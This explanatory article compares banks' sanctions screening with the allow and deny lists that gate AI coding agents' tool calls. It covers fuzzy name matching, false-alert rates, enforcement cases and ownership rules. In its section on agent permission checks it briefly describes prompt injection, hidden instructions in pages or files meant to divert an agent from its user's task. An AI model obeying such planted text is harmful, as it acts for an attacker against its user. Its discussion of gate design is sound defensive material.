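# Denylists and allowlists for AI agent actions: what sanctions screening teaches

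## What are denylists and allowlists, and how does sanctions screening work?

A denylist is a list of things a system blocks, and the system lets everything else through. With an allowlist, the system permits only what is listed and either blocks everything else or refers it to someone for a decision. A casino that keeps photographs of barred gamblers uses a denylist, while a private club that admits only its members uses an allowlist.

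Developers use both kinds of list to limit AI agents. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools as well as produce text. Each request it makes to run a command, open a page, send a message or make a payment is a tool call. The people who deploy an agent must decide, mostly in advance, which tool calls to allow. Banks have worked on a similar problem for decades. They check their customers and payments against government lists of people, companies and ships that are off limits. This is called sanctions screening, and it is essentially a denylist.

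No list covers everything, so a lot depends on how the system treats items that were left out. For example, an agent might work on a company's files. If its denylist names the usual command for deleting files but omits another program that also deletes them, the agent can still delete files with that program. This is a false negative, a harmful item that the system lets through. If its allowlist omits the program that runs the company's tests, the agent cannot run them, and the work stalls until someone adds the program. This is a false positive, a harmless item that the system blocks or flags.

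Entries that are too broad cause the opposite errors. A denylist that blocks every command containing the word "delete" would stop a harmless search for that word in a document, and an allowlist that permits a whole family of commands also permits the dangerous ones in it. Either method can therefore block a harmless action or permit a dangerous one, but they differ in which of these errors a missing entry causes.

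### The older case for refusing by default

Default deny means that a system refuses an action unless something permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for it in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. One is "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

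Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a secure system must prevent every unauthorised use, and that proving it does would require the designer to anticipate every possible threat. In a large system, the designer will give some objects too little thought, and those objects are safer if the default is "no access". Saltzer and Schroeder add that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to allow access. The second kind of mistake may never come to light in normal use, since few people complain about access they should not have had.

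The point about who notices is more durable because it holds however many threats there are. But someone who keeps running into refusals has a reason to loosen the rules, and another of the eight principles is that a protection mechanism must be easy enough for people to routinely apply it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder were also writing about stored information, where the owner of a file can often name the people who need it. (Their glossary defines an access control list as a list of those with authority to reach an object, which makes it an allowlist.) Naming in advance every command that a useful assistant might need is much harder. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and it seems right to treat default deny the same way for agents.

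### How a payment goes through screening

The main US list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), maintained by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the list contains thousands of names, along with certain ships and aircraft. The British counterpart is the UK Sanctions List, and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the UK Treasury, enforces the financial sanctions. The lists keep changing. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and organisations and improved the identifying details on 22 other entries. The U.S. Treasury wrote in *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* that older entries sometimes lack the details that screening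 needs.

The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines screening as "the comparison of one string of text against another". Banks make that comparison when a customer opens an account and at intervals afterwards. They also screen many payments while they can still stop them.

Suppose a customer of an American bank sends money abroad to a supplier called NVC International. The bank's software picks out the parts of the payment message that could point to a sanctioned party: the names of the sender and recipient, the banks in between, the addresses, and any free text about the payment's purpose. It skips the amount and the date, which the Wolfsberg Group considers irrelevant to screening.

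The software then cleans the text. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, built a cleaning routine at the Federal Reserve Board. It converts text to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and expands common abbreviations, so that "ltd" becomes "limited". Their test data pair a name from OFAC's lists, NPC International, with a variant that refers to the same company, "N.P.C. Int'l", and with a lookalike that does not, "NVC International". Turning "N.P.C. Int'l" into "NPC International" takes twelve single-character edits before cleaning and none afterward, provided the routine has a rule that expands "intl". Cleaning can introduce mistakes, since "St." in an address may stand for "Street" or "Saint".

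Fuzzy matching comes next. It scores how alike two strings are, so that near matches turn up as well as exact ones. One widely used score, the Levenshtein or edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that it takes to turn one string into the other. After cleaning, "npc international" and "nvc international" are each 17 characters long, counting the space, and they differ by one substitution. On a scale from 0 to 100 their similarity is

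$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{17}\right) \approx 94.$$

Other methods give extra weight to matching characters at the start of a name, or sort the words in each name alphabetically before comparing them so that word order doesn't matter.

The threshold is the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. Allen and Hatfield treat settings between 80 and 95 as realistic. At a threshold of 90, the payment to NVC International sets off an alert, but at 95 it correctly goes through. However, a payment to the sanctioned company with one letter of its name mistyped would also score 94 and go through. Both payments get the same score under edit distance, so no threshold can separate them. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, a free public tool, has a slider for the threshold, and OFAC recommends no particular setting.

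A missed match lets a dangerous party move money and can bring a penalty, while a false match ties up staff, delays the payment and irritates the customer. The proportion of a bank's alerts that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all payments that actually involve a sanctioned party.

At a threshold of 90, our payment now waits for a reviewer to check whether the alert is a true match. Following OFAC's recommended procedure, updated in September 2026, she first identifies which list triggered the alert, because screening software often includes lists from other agencies or from the software vendor. She then reads the full entry and compares it with the bank's information on the recipient. For a company, that means its location, registration number and known addresses; for a person, it would include date of birth and nationality. A shared address may prove little, since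 many businesses can register at the same one. If the bank needs more information, it can ask for documents such as the company's registration papers. Some banks require a second person to approve the decision. If the reviewer can reasonably conclude that NVC International is a different company from the one on the list, the bank releases the payment.

If the match is real, she checks whether a licence or an exemption allows the payment. If neither does, and a sanctioned party has an interest in the money, the bank blocks the payment and puts the funds into a separate interest-bearing account. The funds still belong to the sanctioned party but cannot move without OFAC's authorisation. If a payment involves no blocked person but is forbidden for another reason, such as a link to a sanctioned country, the bank rejects it. The bank must report a block or a rejection to OFAC within 10 business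 days.

The bank now decides whether a match is real. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) generally advised a bank without an exact match to talk to OFAC before blocking anything. Under the 2026 procedure, OFAC declines to confirm potential matches or false positives.

Once the bank has cleared NVC International, it will not want to do so again with every invoice. Some organisations keep a list of parties that they have investigated and found harmless, which OFAC calls a "false hit list", and their software suppresses the alerts that those names would cause. This is in effect an allowlist inside a denylist system. It saves much repeated work, but Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the same shortcut in computers, because a system that stores the result of an old check has to update that result whenever the facts change.

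### Who has to comply

US sanctions bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Their basic obligation is not to violate the sanctions. Screening is the most common way to try to comply, and OFAC describes it as something they "may choose" to use.

Choosing well does not rule out a penalty, because civil liability can be strict. OFAC can penalise someone who did not know, and had no reason to know, that a transaction was forbidden, though it may treat a sound compliance programme as a mitigating factor. As of January 2025, OFAC lists the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute as $377,700 per violation.

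Britain adopted a similar rule in 2022. Under OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, the office can impose a penalty of up to £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater, if it is satisfied on the balance of probabilities that a breach occurred. It does not have to show what the offender knew or suspected. The change did not affect criminal prosecution, which can lead to seven years in prison.

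*A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (Firth and O'Connor, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which OFSI penalised a bank for two payments to a company that a sanctioned person had recently acquired. The bank had screened the company, but no alert appeared because the screening vendor's data did not cover the company's ownership. A company can be off limits because of who owns it, even when its own name is on no list. OFSI imposed the penalty even though it found no evidence of intent, knowledge or actual suspicion. A bank that can be penalised for violations it did not know about has good reason to set its threshold low and accept the extra alerts.

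### How a tool call goes through a permission check

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, also have their commands screened against lists. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual design for agents that work in a terminal, the text window where a programmer types commands to the operating system. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples of these agents. The AI model proposes a command, and the surrounding software checks it against a denylist and then an allowlist before it runs. Commands on neither list make up the ask-list, and a person, or another model in some newer designs, decides whether to allow them.

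GitHub's terminal agent, Copilot CLI, works this way. One example in GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* permits every command of git, a program that records changes to code, except `git push`, which sends those changes to a shared server. Suppose an agent with these settings needs an extra software package to fix a bug and proposes running `npm install`. No rule covers that command, so Copilot pauses and asks the user, who can refuse, approve the command once, approve it for the rest of the session, or save the approval for that project.

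If the agent had proposed `git commit`, which records changes on the user's own machine, the allowlist would have let it run without a prompt. The denylist would have blocked `git push`, even though it also matches the rule that allows all git commands. A deny rule overrides both a saved approval and the setting that allows everything. Commands that only read, such as a search through files, run without a prompt.

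Saving an approval moves an item from the ask-list to the allowlist. Copilot limits a saved command to one project, but when a user permanently approves a web address, the approval covers the whole domain in every later session. As with the banks' lists of cleared parties, an old decision replaces a new check. Users who have seen many requests can develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, which can fill the allowlist with entries that nobody considered.

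The order of precedence also varies between settings. Copilot lets users restrict which tools the model can choose from at all, by naming either the tools to keep or the tools to exclude. If a user does both, GitHub applies the allowlist and ignores the denylist, even though the denylist takes precedence in its rule for permissions.

The gate is needed even when the user is honest, because agents read web pages, messages and files written by strangers. Any of these may carry a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions intended to divert the agent from its user's task. Chen and Lin therefore assume that a command reaching the gate may be an attacker's. A sandbox is a different kind of protection, an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach, whatever command it runs. GitHub advises users to consider a sandbox before giving Copilot broad permissions,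 because a shell command can do anything the user's own account can.

In sanctions screening, a bank's reviewer sees only payments that resemble an entry on the denylist, and the rest go through without review. A coding agent instead prompts its user about any command that fits neither its denylist nor its allowlist. Unfamiliar commands therefore get at least a glance, but the prompts can become very numerous. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide which actions the system should block by name, which it should permit by name, and who should decide about the others.

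## Why does sanctions screening stop so many innocent payments?

Many people and companies have names that resemble a name on a sanctions list, which causes false alerts. Hardly any payments involve someone who is actually on a list, so the false alerts vastly outnumber the true ones even when the software is good.

### Near names and the threshold

Suppose a sanctions list includes a fictional man named Tomas Belnikov. A bank may receive his name in several spellings, and it will also receive the names of unrelated people. The table compares six names with the entry, using the same edit-distance formula as for NVC International. When two names differ in length, the formula uses the length of the longer one.

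| Name on the payment | Whose name it is | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Belnikov | The listed man | 1 | 93 |
| Tomas Melnikov | Someone else | 1 | 93 |
| Tomasz Belnikow | The listed man | 2 | 87 |
| Tomas Reznikov | Someone else | 2 | 86 |
| Thomas Belnikoff | The listed man | 3 | 81 |
| Tomas Sotnikov | Someone else | 3 | 79 |

At a threshold of 90, the software catches one of the three spellings of the listed man's name and also stops Mr Melnikov. Lowering the threshold to 80 catches all three spellings but stops Mr Reznikov too. Lowering it to 75 catches no more spellings and also stops Mr Sotnikov. With real customers, each further reduction tends to stop more innocent people for every extra spelling it catches, because one man's name has only a handful of plausible spellings, while the number of strangers with similar enough names keeps growing. An innocent person named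 Tomas Belnikov scores 100, so the software stops him at any threshold.

Edit distance also doesn't account for how letters sound. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, give the example of "Kim" and "Gim", two spellings of the same Korean surname that differ by one substitution. Because the name is so short, that single edit lowers the score to 67, below any threshold a bank is likely to use. Two versions of a long company name can differ by several edits and still score above 90.

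Banks can tell namesakes apart by scoring other details as well as the name. Kim and Yang describe a common practice in the Netherlands, where the name counts for 70 percent of the score and the date and place of birth for 15 percent each. The name can get partial credit for a close match, but the date and place must match exactly. An innocent Tomas Belnikov with a different date and place of birth would then score 70. The listed man would score 87 if his name were spelled "Thomas Belnikoff" but his date and place of birth were right.

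This depends on the bank having the details. If it has neither the date nor the place of birth, the score for "Thomas Belnikoff" drops to 57, below that of the innocent namesake. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, reported in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) that some customer records had missing or placeholder dates of birth. Payment messages usually contain even less identifying information than customer records.

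### Why rare matches make most alerts false

In this invented example, a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, 10 of which involve a sanctioned party. Its software flags 90 percent of those 10 and 0.5 percent of the innocent payments.

The software catches 9 of the 10 sanctioned payments. It also flags 0.5 percent of the 999,990 innocent ones, or about 5,000. The bank therefore has about 5,009 alerts, of which only 9, or 0.18 percent, are correct.

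In general, if $p$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of sanctioned payments that the software detects, and $f$ the share of innocent payments that it flags, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

People use "false positive rate" both for $f$ and for the share of alerts that are false. In this example, $f$ is 0.5 percent and the share of false alerts is 99.8 percent, so it matters which one a vendor or bank means.

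Catching more of the sanctioned payments hardly changes the share of alerts that are right. If the software caught all 10, that share would rise from 0.18 percent to 0.20 percent. Cutting $f$ to a tenth would help more, but fewer than 2 percent of alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, the software could flag only about one innocent payment in 111,000.

Even software that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of innocent payments has to be very accurate, because it compares each payment with every name on the list. If the list has 10,000 names and errors are independent, the software can make only about one mistake in every two million comparisons to stay at that rate. Each name that a government adds to the list increases the chance that an innocent customer will resemble someone on it.

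### How many live alerts are false?

The claim that 90 to 95 percent of sanctions alerts are false positives is common but weakly supported. *Instant Payments*, an article in the trade magazine ACAMS Today, cites the consultancy McKinsey & Company as saying that up to 90 percent of hits from common systems are invalid. But that figure is for transaction monitoring systems, a term that usually means software for spotting suspicious patterns of payments. Kim and Yang say that over 90 percent of sanctions alerts are false positives, but they present no data of their own. Neither source includes a count of live sanctions alerts.

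The true share may well be higher. In its 2022 impact assessment for a law on instant payments, the European Union reported that as many as 99.8 percent of flagged payments turn out to be innocent, nearly the same as in the invented example. But the figure comes from payment firms and industry feedback, and the firms had an interest in showing that the old method worked badly.

British data show a similar pattern. Among firms that reported automated or repeated screening in 2024–25, the FCA found that 95 percent had identified no true matches among their clients since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. As far as those firms know, every alert they cleared was false, though their software may have missed true matches. Many of them may be small firms with few foreign customers, so the percentages do not describe the large banks that handle most international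 payments.

There is good reason to think that the great majority of alerts are false, but there is no reliable figure yet for the share. Firms could provide one, because the FCA also found that they commonly track true matches and false positives, but its report gives no totals. Payment firms in the EU must now report the share of transactions they reject because of EU sanctions, and the European Banking Authority (2026) has set out how national authorities will pass the numbers on.

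### What regulators found when they tested the software

The FCA built a tool to feed test names into firms' screening systems. *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), which covers assessments of more than 90 firms, reports that some systems were so sensitive that they overwhelmed busy teams with false positives, while others missed sanctioned people after minor changes to their names. Several firms did not understand how their vendor had set up the software, so they could not tell which problem they had.

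By 2026 the FCA had assessed over 150 firms. When the test used a name exactly as it appears on the UK list, 90 percent of alerts identified the right party. When the name was changed slightly, such as with a different spelling, 75 percent did. Both results improved during the programme.

Some of the causes were mundane. Certain systems ignored one-word names or names containing digits, and some names exceeded the software's character limit. Titles could also lower a score below the threshold. With the formula above, adding "General" to "Tomas Belnikov" adds eight characters, including the space, and lowers a perfect score to 64. A threshold low enough to flag him would also flag many unrelated people, whereas stripping titles before matching has almost no downside.

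The published percentages come from tests on names that really were on the list, so they measure how well the software finds sanctioned parties but not how often it stops anyone else. A bank could improve its result in such a test by lowering the threshold for a match, and the extra false alerts would appear only in its alert queue.

### What the alerts do to reviewers and customers

In the invented example, a reviewer clears more than 550 false alerts for each true one. If she handles 40 alerts a day, she will see a true match about once every 14 working days. These conditions favor approval fatigue, because clearing the alert is nearly always correct.

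The FCA's findings show overload more clearly than boredom. In 2023 it reported that many firms had significant backlogs of alerts. The strain left teams unsure which alerts to handle first and made mistakes more likely. In one case from the 2026 report, analysts at a wholesale bank were under pressure to meet internal targets and skipped a mandatory escalation step. They missed the link between a ship and its sanctioned owner, and the bank processed salary payments connected with his vessels. At another bank the software issued a correct alert, but the payments went out before staff had restricted the accounts.

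Too many false positives can therefore cause false negatives. When a bank lowers its matching threshold, it flags more sanctioned names, but reviewers may miss some of them if the bank does not hire enough people to read the extra alerts.

British banks and building societies increased their UK staff in financial crime roles from about 11,300 in 2019–20 to about 20,000 in 2024–25, counted as full-time posts, according to figures the FCA released in 2025. These roles also cover fraud and money laundering, so sanctions alerts explain only part of the increase.

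The main harm to customers is delay. In the FCA's 2026 report, 47 percent of firms said they resolve payment alerts within one working day on average, while around a fifth take three to five days. For alerts on customers' names, more than a quarter of firms take three to five days. A wait like that may be a nuisance for a company paying an invoice and a serious problem for someone sending money to a relative in hospital.

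A euro instant payment has to arrive within about ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review it, so banks that screened each payment rejected the ones their software flagged. In the EU's 2022 assessment, payment firms reported rejecting between 0.4 and 9.4 percent of their cross-border instant payments. The average was 3.5 percent, although only 11 firms supplied figures. The rate was close to zero for ordinary transfers, which staff have time to review. The EU put the number of cross-border instant payments in 2020 at roughly 15 million, so a 3.5 percent rejection rate would mean about 525,000 failed payments a year, nearly all of them innocent. Some firms delayed offering cross-border instant payments partly because of these rejections.

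### Checking customers instead of payments

The European Union dealt with this for instant euro payments in a 2024 regulation. Each bank now checks its own customers against the EU's lists of parties whose assets are frozen, instead of screening each payment against those lists. It must do so at least once a day, and again as soon as a new listing takes effect. Since the sender's bank and the recipient's bank must both do this, neither the sender nor the recipient should be a listed party.

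A customer who makes fifty payments in a day now needs one check instead of fifty. The bank can also take the time to investigate a match using the customer's date of birth and documents, because no payment is waiting. Some EU countries already handled domestic instant payments this way.

The change covers only EU asset freezes and bans on providing funds to listed parties. It leaves out trade restrictions and other governments' lists, including OFAC's. It also relies on every bank in the system knowing its customers well. The EU expected to save €5.5 billion to €7.6 billion a year by eliminating manual reviews. That estimate deserves some caution because it depends on staffing figures from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells screening products.

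### Can language models tell the names apart?

Where banks still have to compare names, comparing them more accurately might reduce false alerts. Allen and Hatfield tested this with large language models. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and compared each with an identical copy, a variant with the same meaning, a lookalike with a different meaning, and a random string, for a total of 2,756 comparisons. They wrote the variants and lookalikes with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviewing its output in small batches.

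Models from four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova) then scored every pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared the results with those of several fuzzy methods at thresholds between 80 and 95. The best fuzzy method was a "weighted ratio", which runs several kinds of comparison, adjusts their scores and keeps the highest. Compared with it, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives on average and detected 11 percent more true matches. Smaller models from the same families produced 80 percent fewer false positives and detected about as many true matches.

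The fuzzy methods gave true variants and lookalikes similar scores on average, the same problem as with NVC International. The language models scored most lookalikes below 10 and most true variants above 90, so the choice of threshold made little difference. They could distinguish, for instance, an abbreviation such as "Int'l" for "International" from a changed letter in a company's name, which probably means a different company.

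Simple rules can supply part of this knowledge. On uncleaned text, the models detected 40 percent more true matches than the average fuzzy method, but their lead shrank to about 17 percent after Allen and Hatfield expanded the common abbreviations. Cleaning the text did little to close the gap in false positives, which is where the models could help a bank most.

The larger models were also slow, taking about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy algorithms took about seven milliseconds. At the larger models' pace, comparing one payment with 10,000 list entries one at a time would take an hour and a quarter.

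Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to a language model. The system counts identical strings as a match. For all other pairs, it calculates the weighted ratio, treats anything below 45 as a non-match and anything above 98 as a match, and sends the rest to the model. This cut the larger models' average runtime by 45 percent with virtually no change in accuracy. Using only the fastest model halved the runtime again. The researchers chose 45 and 98 using results from the same test data, so a bank would have to find its own limits.

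If the 92 percent reduction held at the invented bank, its 5,000 false alerts would fall to 400, but only about 2 percent of the remaining alerts would be correct.

It is uncertain whether this would hold in real screening. Half of the pairs in the test were true matches, compared with one payment in 100,000 in the example, and the difficult cases were invented with the help of a model. The names and addresses came from ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, while the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because so many are transliterations. They also compared pairs of strings rather than searching a full list, and 2,756 comparisons are far too few to reveal an error that happens once in two million. Language technology can also increase false alerts. When Kim and Yang added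 language processing to a simple fuzzy matcher, their program found more true matches but also raised more false alerts.

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested personal names against the full UK and EU sanctions lists, with 7,103 entries for people. Huyut fixed the hypotheses and tests before running the models. Of the 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 stood for listed people and 11,000 for innocent ones, including many deliberate namesakes. A fuzzy screen with a threshold of 85 raised the alerts, and three openly available language models decided which customers to clear under a written bank policy.

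The screen found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". A second method, comparing numerical representations of names, raised this to 74 percent. The rest never triggered an alert on their own entry, so no human or model reviewer could have caught them from such an alert.

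Without a further check, reviewers would have had to investigate 135.5 innocent customers for every 1,000 screened. A rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth clearly conflicted with the list cut that to 24.4, and the three models cut it to 16.9, 7.0 and 0.6. (The many namesakes make these rates higher than a bank should expect.) But the models also cleared about 2 percent of the listed people who had been correctly flagged.

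At first, the models seemed about as safe as the date rule. Huyut then found that 21 of the synthetic customers had wrongly constructed birth dates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed the safety test. One model kept treating small date discrepancies as proof of a different person, although the policy did not allow this. Another often assessed the name and date as compatible and then cleared the customer anyway, so someone who read only its reasons would have seen nothing wrong.

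Huyut suggests that ordinary code should compare the dates, which it can do without error, and that a model should judge only the names. Huyut did not test this combination. A bank that tried it would need people to recheck a sample of the alerts the model cleared, since any sanctioned customers it missed would be among those.

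## How do sanctioned parties get past a list of names?

Some payments to sanctioned parties never trigger an alert. The software may not recognise the form of the name, or someone may have removed the name from the payment message. The money may also go to an unlisted company owned by a listed party. Official cases show all three, and in several of them nobody seems to have been trying to evade sanctions.

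### Names in a different form

In 2008 Apple agreed to distribute apps made by SIS d.o.o., a small Slovenian software company. On February 24, 2015, OFAC put SIS on the SDN List as a narcotics trafficker, along with Savo Stjepanovic, its director and majority owner. Apple compared the new entries with its developers' names the same day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later explained that its software had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in its records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the list.

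The "d.o.o." in "SIS d.o.o." is only the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". If a program treats capital and small letters as different characters, turning "SIS DOO" into "SIS d.o.o." takes six edits. The longer version has ten characters, so the pair scores 40 under the edit-distance formula. (OFAC also quotes the list entry as "SIS D.O.O."; if that spelling is right, only the full stops differed and the score would be 70.) Converting both names to lower case and removing the punctuation raises the score to 100.

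Apple also had an address for SIS that matched the one on the list, and its records contained Stjepanovic's full name. But Apple screened only the people whom an account named as "developers", and he was an "account administrator".

Apple didn't find SIS until it improved its software two years later. By then SIS had moved the apps. In April 2015 it transferred some of them to a company formed a few days after the listing, and that September it transferred the rest to another company, whose owner took over the SIS account and replaced its bank details with his own. No employee reviewed these changes, and Apple ran no new screening. In February 2017 Apple stopped paying the SIS account but kept paying the company that had received the first batch of apps. It made 47 payments in all for the blocked apps and settled with OFAC for $466,912.

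The missed match was Apple's mistake, and nothing in OFAC's account suggests that SIS contributed to it. The transfers look more like evasion because of their timing, though OFAC does not accuse SIS of that. A correct match on the first day would have prevented the transfers, because Apple would have had to freeze the apps before SIS could move them.

Amazon's failures were broader. OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018 Amazon accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from staff at the embassies of sanctioned countries, and from people on the SDN List. Its software let through orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea". "Krimea" is one substitution away from "Crimea" and scores 83, so whether a fuzzy matcher would have caught it depends on the threshold. Matching on "Yalta" would have required a list of Crimean towns as well as the region's name.

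In several hundred other cases, the software failed to flag listed people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly, so fuzzy matching is irrelevant to those cases. OFAC attributes the violations mainly to screening that did not fully analyse the customer and transaction data Amazon already had.

The orders, mostly for inexpensive retail goods, were worth about $269,000 in total. OFAC describes no attempt by the customers to disguise themselves, and someone who types "Krimea" is probably using a familiar spelling. The legal maximum penalty was over $1 billion, but Amazon paid $134,523, half the value of the transactions, because it had reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider them egregious.

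In one experiment, requests under listed people's own names also got through. UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* describes how researchers sent about 5,000 emails to law firms and other providers of corporate services, asking for help setting up international bank accounts and shell companies, which have no real business of their own. Half of the emails used the names of people under Russia sanctions, and the rest came from invented customers in countries with little corruption, such as Australia.

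In 2019 and 2020, the sanctioned names had about the same access to these services as the others. By May 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they found it much harder to get access. The names were no easier to recognise than before, so the improvement probably came from providers paying more attention. Some of the providers may have had no legal duty to apply the sanctions, which makes this weaker evidence about banks.

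### Names that someone removed

In June 2014 BNP Paribas, a large French bank, agreed to plead guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba between 2004 and 2012. To hide these customers, it told other banks to leave their names out of payments passing through the United States, and it deleted names from messages itself. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, which draws on facts the bank admitted.

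In 2006, some of the Cuban payments reached the United States with the Cuban names still in them and were blocked. BNP Paribas then removed the references to Cuba and sent the money again as a single sum. The block stopped the original payments, but the bank also learned from it which information it had to conceal. A sender who can see that a payment failed, and who is free to rewrite it, can try again knowing more about what the screening catches.

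Better matching would not have helped, because the sender wrote the text that the American banks' software checked, and that text contained nothing to match. A rule could instead reject payments that leave certain fields empty. That would also stop some honest payments with careless paperwork, and a determined sender could still enter a false name.

BNP Paribas also routed Sudanese payments through what the Justice Department calls "satellite banks", which disguised its own role and that of its Sudanese clients. In August 2005 one of its senior compliance officers wrote that nine Arab banks had accounts with it only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and that "we are circumventing the US embargo", but the bank continued. Another client was a Dubai petroleum company that was effectively a front for an Iranian one.

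Using satellite banks was a form of layering, the practice of putting companies, intermediaries or successive steps between a forbidden party and the transaction that someone checks. The satellite banks were real banks with their own names, so a message could accurately name one of them and still conceal the client.

The case was extremely large, but the Manhattan district attorney counted it as the seventh major sanctions case against a large international bank that his office had resolved since 2009. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, the court ordered the bank in 2015 to forfeit $8.83 billion, about as much as it had moved, and to pay a fine of $140 million. Apple and Amazon had paid half the value of their transactions or less. The authorities treat deliberate disguise as a different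 kind of offence from a bad filter, even though the screening software raises no alert in either case.

### A listed owner behind an unlisted company

Apple's second case arose from ownership rather than a misspelled or missing name. Apple Distribution International, an Irish subsidiary, pays app developers from a bank account in Britain. One of those developers was Okko, a Russian streaming service. Okko was not on the UK list, but whether anyone could lawfully pay it depended on who owned it. The dates in the table come from OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026).

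| Date in 2022 | Event | Okko's funds under UK sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Britain lists Sberbank, the Russian bank that owns Okko | Frozen |
| May 17 | Sberbank sells Okko to JSC New Opportunities, which is not listed | Not frozen |
| June 6 | Apple Distribution orders a payment of £356,429.27 | Not frozen |
| June 29 | Britain lists New Opportunities | Frozen |
| June 30 | The first payment goes through, and Apple Distribution orders another of £279,189.48 | Frozen |
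| July 28 | The other payment goes through | Frozen |

In March 2026 OFSI fined Apple Distribution £390,000 for payments totalling £635,618.75. The first payment was lawful when the company ordered it but had become unlawful by the time it went through. OFSI accepted that there had been little time to cancel it, and included it in the penalty only because another payment followed a month later.

Better string matching would have solved the Slovenian case, but it would not have helped here because the two companies were linked by ownership, which their names did not show. Without their company suffixes, "okko" and "new opportunities" have a similarity score of 12, and a threshold low enough to match them would flag almost every payment.

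Several press articles had reported the sale, however. The UK government's published reasons for listing New Opportunities also mentioned that it had bought digital companies from Sberbank in May 2022, though OFSI does not say that those reasons named Okko. Apple Distribution had relied mostly on developers' own certifications and on ownership data from outside vendors, who did not pick up the sale in time. OFSI thought the company should have asked Russian developers directly who owned them, and Apple Distribution has since committed to doing so.

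OFSI found no sign that Apple Distribution intended to break the rules or had cause to suspect it was doing so. OFSI also does not say that Sberbank sold Okko to evade sanctions, although it mentions public reports that other Russian owners were transferring assets for that purpose. Apple Distribution was penalised because it did not know about a change of ownership, like the bank that OFSI penalised in May 2026 over a sanctioned person's newly acquired company.

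In both Apple cases, Apple kept acting on an earlier result. SIS's apps changed hands after Apple's screening on the day of the listing, and Okko changed hands after Apple had accepted it as a developer. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this problem with stored results in computers.

### How the 50 percent rule works

Governments cannot list every company that a sanctioned person owns, so they extend the list with a rule about ownership. The United States uses the 50 percent rule. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if one or more blocked parties own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on any list.

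Two features of the rule matter a great deal. The stakes of different blocked owners are added together, which lawyers call aggregation. And once a company is blocked, it counts as a blocked owner of other companies, so the rule can work its way down a chain. If $s_{ij}$ is the share of company $j$ that owner $i$ holds directly, then company $j$ is blocked when

$$\sum_{i \in B} s_{ij} \geq 0.5,$$

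where $B$ is the set of blocked parties. To apply it, a bank starts with the names on the list, adds every company that meets the condition, and repeats the calculation with the larger set until it finds no more.

Suppose Tomas Belnikov, the fictional listed man from the name-matching example, has invested in some companies with Irina Sandova, the only other listed person in this example.

| Company | Direct owners | Share held by blocked parties | Blocked? |
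|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Holdings | Belnikov 35%, Sandova 15%, others 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Birch Shipping | Alder 50%, others 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Cedar Foods | Birch 30%, Belnikov 19%, others 51% | 49% | No |

Neither Belnikov nor Sandova owns half of Alder alone, but together they do, so Alder is blocked. Alder's half of Birch then counts in full, so Birch is blocked too. A clerk who multiplied the percentages would conclude that the two listed people own only a quarter of Birch and would wrongly release a payment to it. Cedar is not blocked, because blocked parties own only 49 percent of it.

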